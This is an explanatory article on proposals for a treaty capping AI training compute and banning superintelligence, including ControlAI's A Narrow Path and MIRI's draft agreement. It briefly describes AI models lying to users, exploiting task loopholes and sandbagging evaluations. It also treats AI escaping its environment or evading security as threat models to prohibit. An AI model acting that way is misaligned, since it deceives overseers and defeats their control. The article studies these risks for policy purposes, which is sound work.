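# Proposals for a global cap on AI computing power and an international halt on superintelligence

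## What the proposals ask for and where they came from

Since 2023, several groups outside government have drawn up plans for a treaty under which states would limit the computing power anyone may use to train artificial intelligence (AI). The plans would also ban building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The two best-developed proposals are *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by ControlAI, a campaign group in London, and a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their supporters think that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, and that no company or country can prevent this by holding back alone. As of December 2026, no government has adopted either proposal as policy.

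### The terms, and why the proposals regulate chips

The drafts have to define superintelligence by what it could do, and their definitions differ. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) describes it as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a stricter definition, requiring AI to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly apply any of these tests to a model halfway through its training. The annotated draft avoids this problem by presuming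 that unauthorised AI development that breaks the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Those limits are mostly on computing power, or "compute".

During training, a model learns from data as a program adjusts the billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. The drafts measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that the annotated draft rates at 990 trillion FLOP/s. A cluster with sixteen times that capacity has 16 H100-equivalents, whichever chips it contains.

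Either measure can be converted into the other. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling both Miotti and MIRI chose, would take a single H100 about 32 years at its rated speed, or a thousand of them about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has held, and for how long, can therefore work out the largest model the site could have trained.

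Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but these, like finished models, are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Few firms make the chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Compute is also easy to count, and even outsiders can keep a rough tally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing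 power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, registering the world's chips becomes a much bigger job with each year of delay.

Sastry and colleagues did not themselves recommend a cap. The group of nineteen, several of them then at OpenAI, disagreed about which controls, if any, would be desirable, and they listed weaknesses that any cap shares. Some narrow models are dangerous and need little compute. Controls give developers a reason to evade them, and monitoring threatens privacy and can concentrate power. Algorithmic progress is the most awkward problem for a fixed ceiling, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of FLOP needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was. A ceiling that nobody lowers will therefore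 allow increasingly capable models, which is why MIRI's draft restricts some AI research as well as training.

### A pause, a cap and a ban

Public argument about these proposals often runs together three demands that differ in what they forbid and for how long.

A temporary pause stops frontier training for a set time. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

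A compute cap is a legal limit on training compute, the size of chip clusters, or both. It applies regardless of what a model can do, so it can ban harmless models above the limit and allow dangerous ones below it. In return, inspectors can check compliance by counting chips or computations.

A ban on superintelligence applies no matter how a developer builds it. The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The statement doesn't specify a compute limit in FLOP or an inspectorate, and people can sign it without having a view on either.

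The treaty drafts combine a cap with a ban. The second article of Miotti's draft prohibits AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of compute, and a separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute. Miotti calls the threshold an imperfect proxy, so the ban covers what it misses. MIRI's agreement has the same structure, and its halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development can proceed safely, which they think could take decades.

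### The argument for a halt and the main objection

The case for a halt, as Scher and colleagues present it, rests on the risk of losing control of AI. An automated process sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can read the model's goals from them or change those goals by adjusting them by hand. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Once AI can do AI research, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A single such system with the wrong goals, built anywhere, could disempower humanity for good, so restraint by careful developers achieves little unless everyone else is bound too. Scher and colleagues add that the catastrophe need not be likely to justify a halt, since a 10% chance of extinction is far above the risk governments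 tolerate in fields such as the nuclear industry. They take that figure from surveys and public statements by experts. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform humans at every task. The argument depends most on the premise that developers will not solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues support this premise with what they call general intuitions, and say that they do not fully defend it.

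People who reject a halt mostly deny that the danger is fixed in this way, and fear what would happen if only the cautious stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He had nevertheless called in September for slower progress in capabilities, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American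 lead over China, so an international deal is probably unavoidable. Scher and colleagues had estimated that a lone American pause would gain around six months. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long safe design would take and whether China would agree to wait.

### From an open letter to a draft agreement

The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, asked AI laboratories to agree to a pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. It did not propose a treaty. Its long list of other requests included official tracking of large pools of computing power.

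A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained in TIME why he had not signed. He wrote that six months was better than nothing but far too little for a problem that might take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, a record of every graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip used for AI) sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most of what the later drafts contain already appears briefly in this essay. Two days after publication, Yudkowsky added a note saying he did not expect the policy to be adopted.

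Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote the falling cap on computing power into a draft treaty in November 2023, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The draft has definitions, two thresholds and a yearly review conference in Geneva, but few provisions for checking compliance. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections and an international agency. Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Its plan starts with measures in individual countries and is meant to keep superintelligence from being built for twenty years. Miotti (2026) was still pressing governments for a prohibition this September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

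The other line of proposals came from MIRI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The annotated treaty on the book's website states that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that its numbers are guesses. MIRI's governance researchers were already working on a fuller version. In a talk before the book came out, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher named the book as a core motivation for a global treaty. The finished agreement appeared in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on precedents.

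Between the letter and the agreement, the requested halt grew from six months to possibly decades, and the request shifted from companies to states, above all the United States and China. MIRI does not expect those two to accept the whole text at once, and its later summary sketches a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come next, and only then negotiated limits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presented in July 2026, is a later and more detailed attempt to imagine the politics, a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices.

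### How a treaty comes about

Private people drafted all of these texts, but according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, only states and international organisations with treaty-making power can conclude a treaty.

1. A government, or a group of them, proposes a treaty and invites others to negotiate.
2. States send representatives. Most of these need "full powers", a document from their government that authorises them to negotiate or sign; presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not.
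3. The negotiators settle the wording and adopt it, as a rule with the consent of all the states taking part, or at an international conference by a two-thirds vote.
4. States sign. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms, though it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from defeating the treaty's purpose.
5. States ratify, usually after getting approval at home and passing whatever laws the treaty needs. Those that come later can accede, with the same legal effect.
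6. The treaty enters into force, typically once a fixed number of states have consented. Miotti's draft set that number at two.

A state sponsor is the government that takes the first step and then keeps the others moving. The treaty against landmines shows how much can depend on one. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, six non-governmental organisations began campaigning for a ban in 1992, and in October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched a formal process. Canada invited like-minded states to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a treaty that did not yet exist, an invitation the campaigners could not have issued themselves. A core group of states then gathered support region by region, and the number of governments in favour of a binding ban rose from about fifty to over a hundred, according to a brochure of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention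 (2017). Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, fourteen months after Axworthy's announcement.

A state that signs a treaty has entered a legal process, whereas a person who signs an open letter has only expressed an opinion, and such signatures cannot ratify a treaty however many there are. Members of parliament are in much the same position when they act without their government. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban, and that the government had declined. Bills to ban superintelligence are before legislators in Britain and the United States (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but a national law would not commit any other state.

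The treaty that MIRI has in mind would need more than a willing sponsor. The landmine ban went ahead in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China, but Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential to a halt because most frontier AI development takes place there. They wrote in 2025 that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one.

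## A Narrow Path: national bans first, then a treaty

ControlAI's plan begins with national laws, so countries can act before Washington and Beijing agree, and the harder bargaining between rivals comes later. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries adopt laws and set up institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1 (Stability) adds international institutions so that the national measures can withstand rogue developers and rivalry between states. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

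Miotti explained the choice of twenty years in a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Having a definite number made the planners check whether the measures together would last that long, whereas a vaguer goal would have let them settle for measures that help a little. Twenty years also allows for slow governments and delays. The plan estimated that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away, so the ban would have to last past the end of that range.

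### What a country would prohibit

ControlAI has turned the first phase into briefs for individual governments. According to its *Direct Institutional Plan*, the briefs cover policies that countries can adopt immediately. The general version, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, lists four prohibitions, which apply to a model regardless of how much compute its developer used.

One ban covers superintelligence itself, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The others target precursor abilities that could lead to superintelligence or let a system escape human control before then.

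The ban on AI that improves other AI targets recursive self-improvement. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, argues that the leading companies intend to hand much of their research over to AI systems once they can, and that nobody would be in control after that. This ban has been the most disputed of the four. When *A Narrow Path* was announced on an online forum, one reader objected that such a rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. An author replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AI that a computer arrives at by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write themselves. A reader pointed out in response that developers use optimisation to produce nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. The definition therefore spares ordinary programmers but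 exempts little of the work of AI companies, which have the most reason to fight the rule.

A Narrow Path would also prohibit AI systems that can escape the environment their developers assign to them or reach outside systems and networks, which ControlAI calls environmental breakout. The aim is to stop AI from attacking other computers or evading the security measures around it. The ban covers even authorised access if the regulator considers its degree or scope unsafe. It could therefore apply to commercial agents, programs that browse the web or send email for a user, though how many would depend on the regulator's judgment.

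The last prohibition covers "unbounded" AI, meaning any system for which the developer cannot make a safety case, a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that Miotti had argued for this earlier with Akash Wasil. It contrasts their view with that of another researcher, Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help.

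Who carries the burden of proof matters a great deal because tests of AI models are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change a model's results considerably, and they quote the British government's AI safety institute as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Until tests improve, a strict regulator would probably have to refuse most frontier models, and a lenient one would be approving models based on arguments it could not check.

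The ban on superintelligence has a similar weakness, because nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence. Miotti himself told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that developers know roughly that more computing power produces a more capable model, but cannot say in advance which abilities will appear at which size. A regulator deciding whether a planned model would cross the line has the same problem. The measurement science that would solve it comes only in Phase 2, so the Phase 0 regulator has to rely on compute instead. Compute becomes a less reliable guide as algorithms improve, and Miotti pointed out that a limit on training compute also misses the ability a finished model gains from computing for longer before it answers.

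### Licences and the regulator

Alongside the prohibitions, ControlAI proposes three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres with more than 10^17 FLOP/s, about a hundred H100s | Track the hardware and check who the customers are |
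| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | Show that any changes to the model keep within the rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant capability |

Unlike the ceiling in Miotti's 2023 treaty, the training threshold is a limit that developers may exceed with permission, provided the model breaks none of the four prohibitions. In the American version, anyone seeking an application licence would also have to declare what they will use the model for and in which sectors. Otherwise, ControlAI argued, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use.

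To administer these measures, ControlAI would turn the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023 into independent regulators with legal powers. For the United States, it proposed a commission modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from the regulated companies could fund it. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a model's shutdown.

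Under the general brief, a regulator could penalise a developer by withdrawing its licences, deleting its AI systems or bringing criminal charges. The full plan would also let regulators dissolve a company in extreme cases and auction off its assets.

*A Narrow Path* relies on cloud providers and developers to operate a kill switch for dangerous models. On the forum where its authors presented the plan, a reader objected that these companies might hesitate to use the switch because they would bear the cost. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly, then concluded that the authors probably had something like this in mind for later, once chips have built-in controls.

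### From common rules to a single laboratory

Phase 0 already includes a treaty under which countries adopt the same prohibitions. The institutions of Phase 1 are then meant to keep the countries' rules from diverging again. The most ambitious of these institutions is GUARD, an international research project on advanced AI. In a note to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, summarizes the plan as based on prohibition, with all frontier development going through one international body. A state that joined would give up the right to develop frontier AI alone, or to let its companies do so, in exchange for a part in the common project.

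Two of the plan's authors had proposed such a laboratory before. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Bilge that would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, the only place allowed to build models above a certain amount of compute. The laboratory would also study alignment, and above a second, higher limit nobody could build anything. Miotti and Wasil's version was a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.)

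GUARD would have great power as a laboratory with no lawful competitors, and it would need the industry to consent or at least submit. A reader of the forum announcement thought companies might accept GUARD more readily if it could raise money as they do, by selling shares and subscriptions. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the host suggested to Miotti that worldwide control over what people may build is authoritarian. Miotti answered that the world already forbids people to make nuclear or biological weapons at home, and that few regard this as tyranny. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to any prohibition, but it does not settle who should govern the one laboratory exempt from the ban, which could well be the main question for China or the United States.

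ControlAI described the bargain differently to the American government. Its March 2025 submission recommended a deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and pay a fair share of the costs of research and security. *A Narrow Path*, however, promises a response coordinated among states, not imposed by one on the others. ControlAI had obvious reasons to put American standards first when lobbying Washington, but Chinese officials can also read the submission.

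Once the treaty system is in place, Phase 2 would develop the missing science of measuring intelligence. Miotti compares this to temperature, which people had no proper scale for until experimenters worked one out a few centuries ago. With a comparable scale for AI, engineers could predict what a system will be able to do before they build it, and could design it to be safe from the start. By contrast, he likens the current practice of rewarding a model for answers people like to training an animal with candy and a stick without understanding it. The goal of Phase 2 is what the plan calls transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to speed up science and economic growth but would remain a tool and still fall short of superintelligence.

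### What the first country gains and loses

The main argument for starting with national bans is that they are faster. A country can pass a law without its rivals' consent, and Miotti thinks governments have little time left. In a 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, he warned that within a few years better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips might bring superintelligence within reach of groups too small to monitor, including terrorists. He followed the plan's order, asking the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement.

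Most treaty proposals start at the international level rather than with national bans. Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation; the harms cross borders; and states that compete tend to neglect safety. If a country acts alone, its inspectors have no authority abroad, it remains exposed to whatever others build, and its companies will complain that foreign rivals are pulling ahead.

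Whether a government thinks it worthwhile to move first depends above all on what it believes about superintelligence. ControlAI told American officials that a superintelligence would threaten the United States as soon as it existed, no matter who had built it. If that is right, a country that drops out of the race gives up nothing it could have won, and it removes the danger from its own laboratories. Two governments that both believed this would each have reason to stop regardless of what the other did, and would need a treaty mostly for reassurance. But a government that expects its own engineers to keep control of a superintelligence will see a national ban as handing victory to a rival, and two such governments will each wait for the other to act. The plan's first phase therefore relies more on persuading governments of the danger than on giving them a reason to go first.

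Even a government that accepted the whole argument would lose something useful under the bans, because some prohibited abilities, such as speeding up AI research and accessing outside networks, are valuable long before superintelligence. Miotti plays down this loss. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that AI development would continue during the twenty years and that, at current rates, machines would take over the great majority of labour even without superintelligence. Automation on that scale would be hard to achieve under a strict reading of the ban on unbounded systems.

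The benefits and drawbacks of a national ban also depend on which country goes first. A ban in the United States would remove the most danger, since so many of the leading developers are there, but the country would also give up the most, and MIRI estimates that the ban would gain little time. A country with no frontier developers would give up almost nothing by passing the same law. Its ban would directly make the world only a little safer, but the country would gain a trained regulator and could set an example. A state that has already stopped also has one fewer concession to offer in negotiations. A state could instead pass a law that takes effect only when its rivals pass theirs, but it would then lose the immediate protection that is ControlAI's reason for starting at home.

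### The red-teaming sprint of 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research contests on AI safety, held a "policy sprint" in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. One participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, examined all six of its Phase 0 policies. According to the project page kept by Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*, Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, too few incentives for states to sign the treaty, an inequitable licensing system, and no planning for rare, unforeseen shocks. These were one participant's findings, but the reviewer who assessed the entry agreed that the incentives in Phase 0 were weak. The reviewer also raised the risk of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test.

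ControlAI's own documents support the complaint about definitions. Its general brief would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, but its submission to the American government warns just as strongly against AGI that only matches humans at all economically valuable work. A developer whose model fell between the two could not tell from these texts whether it was legal. The regulator's board would have to decide, and a company with a lot of money at stake would probably challenge the decision in court.

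The incentives are weak because states would accept restrictions in Phase 0 but get most of the benefits, such as a part in GUARD, only in Phase 1. ControlAI's answer, in effect, is that avoiding extinction is reward enough, which will satisfy only governments that already believe extinction is likely. The plan also depends on regulators who can act without political interference. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party, so other states would want their own way to check those regulators' reports.

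Large companies can afford risk plans and licence fees more easily than newcomers can. Automatic approval for minor applications would spare many small firms these costs, but not a small firm that wanted to train a large model. Countries with big AI industries would probably have the most say over where the thresholds are set.

Giftson proposed stricter measures than the plan's, with oversight beginning when factories make the chips and a moratorium on general AI systems until researchers have the tools to analyse them. Giftson conceded that even these would not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. A reader of the forum announcement had already identified what may be the biggest obstacle, which is that governments monitoring large data centres cannot easily stop algorithms from improving. ControlAI's four prohibitions would stop AI systems from finding better algorithms for other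 AI, but human researchers could keep looking for them.

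## How the compute limits are set

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so every proposed cap is partly a guess, and the caps differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Miotti's 2023 treaty and MIRI's agreement would both ban training above 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre would allow it up to 10^27. ControlAI's licensing plan has no fixed ceiling.

| Proposal | Oversight starts at | Ban starts at | Limit on hardware or speed |
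|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None, but states report large concentrations of chips |
| ControlAI's licences (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | No figure; four prohibitions apply at any scale | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre's caps (2025) | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | A model may run at no more than 10^20 FLOP/s |
| MIRI's agreement (2025) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

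MIRI's draft sets a separate limit on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Models learn to solve science problems and behave as assistants during this stage, which includes reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers.

Treaty drafters have mostly chosen lower thresholds than lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training above 10^26. Among the other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Robert Trager and colleagues chose 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25. In Bilge's draft, the joint laboratory's monopoly began at 10^23 and the outright ban at 2.5 × 10^25.

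### The reasons for each level

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, describes 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". GPT-4 had just scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and several leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few years. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Miotti concluded that going much beyond existing models was already risky, and that a cap at this level would have little downside because the vast majority of AI development used far less compute. These reasons support a cap near the 2023 frontier, but they don't show why it should be 10^24 rather than, say, 10^25.

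Scher and colleagues also set the ceiling slightly below the best existing models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The gap is a buffer against algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Their precedent for a limit below what already exists is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

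Scrapping existing AI models would not work, because between 50 and 100 had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these copies, but think governments can prevent large improvements to them. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to do this.

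The lower thresholds are meant to leave ordinary users alone. Models at the 10^22 scale have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist would not reach that scale by accident. Inspectors could also monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to see how quickly algorithms were improving. A cluster at the limit of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A smaller limit would leave less room for cheating but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They still say the limit may have to be lowered to eight.

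Aguirre can set a higher ceiling because its purpose is narrower. The caps, set out in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of Keep the Future Human, are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that they would not prevent dangerous AGI unless they were quite low. For AGI, Aguirre relies mainly on regulation and strict legal liability, in some cases criminal, for systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. The 10^27 FLOP limit covers all the computation that goes into a model's output. The second cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, is meant to keep AI from operating too quickly, but would still let one system use the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

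ControlAI's 10^25, which only triggers the need for a licence, matches the figure in the EU's law.

### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft combines a limit on total FLOP with a limit on unmonitored clusters so that each covers the other's weakness. The FLOP limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, and the cluster limit alone would let the operators of a registered data centre train whatever they liked.

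Suppose somebody sets up sixteen H100s in an office, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Each chip's rated speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s; assume that it reaches 40% of that in practice. The cluster then delivers 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time it would need:

- 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts: about 18 days
- 10^23 FLOP, the ceiling for post-training: about six months
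- 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling for all training: about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate that reaching the first threshold would take 7.3 days and reaching the last would take two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Either way, the owner could within weeks complete a run that should have been reported, but would find it impractical to reach the main ceiling. With 1,000 hidden H100s, the same owner would reach that ceiling in about a month. The draft therefore requires inspection of larger clusters, so that inspectors are present wherever the hardware is fast enough to break the training ban.

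ControlAI's two thresholds are related in a similar way. A data centre just under 10^17 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, would take about eight years to train a model that needed a licence.

The cluster limit gives less protection against illegal post-training. Sixteen chips post-training a downloaded model could reach the 10^23 ceiling in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. An evader might also try to link several small clusters over the internet. MIRI's definition of a cluster covers this, because it includes chips that work together on one job, wherever they are. It also includes machines joined by more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

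The drafts also differ in what they count as an operation. Miotti's treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers, and its definitions give no rate for converting shorter formats. If inspectors converted by the number of bits, the treaty's limit of 10^24 would allow 4 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers. MIRI's rule uses the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to a shorter format.

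### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* permits what a cap of *C* × *g*^*t* would have permitted at the start. Scher and colleagues assume that *g* is three. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that it is about six. If *g* is six, then after about 2.6 years (log 100 / log 6) a 10^24 cap permits what a 10^26 cap would have permitted at the start. If *g* is three, this takes 4.2 years.

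| Years since the start | What 10^24 FLOP is then worth, at 3× a year | At 6× a year | Equally strict cluster limit (H100s), at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The cluster limit is harder to lower than the training cap, which negotiators can always reduce by writing a smaller number of FLOP into a treaty. At the faster rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to less than half an H100 within two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would soon have to monitor gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

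Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size might leave the parties little time to lower the cap.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, think regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months, so Miotti's yearly review conference might come too late. MIRI's draft in principle allows the quickest revisions, since the head of its technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

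A halt might itself slow the erosion, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Compute is the computing power a company devotes to research, and labour includes work by AI systems. If a halt cut research compute to a tenth and left labour unchanged, progress would fall to about 35% of its former speed. The hundredfold gain that takes 2.6 years at the sixfold rate would then take a little over seven years. The exponents are rough, so this is more an illustration than a forecast.

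Labour might not stay unchanged, however, because existing AI systems could continue to do research unless the treaty forbade that too. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). An outside evaluation group had extensive access to the company for the assessment. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic also had good reason to expand its research compute, and concludes that restricting such compute is a promising form of regulation. If METR's figure is right, a halt that limited chips but let AI systems do research would delay AI development less.

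### Which caps would bind now

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a figure it attributes to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally assumed larger numbers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

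A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would still stop frontier training almost everywhere. DeepSeek passed that level with V3. McCandlish expects even a 10^25 threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, so ControlAI's licensing rule, which starts at 10^25, would apply to at least some of them. A 10^26 threshold would not cover most of the year's Claude models. McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, an AI safety law, and has recommended 10^25 since June.

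Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would probably not have blocked any model released so far. The best public evidence on the largest models is outsiders' guesses. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nesov guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the company's next big run, which it has delayed until January 2027. If that guess is right, the run would be the first to exceed Aguirre's cap.

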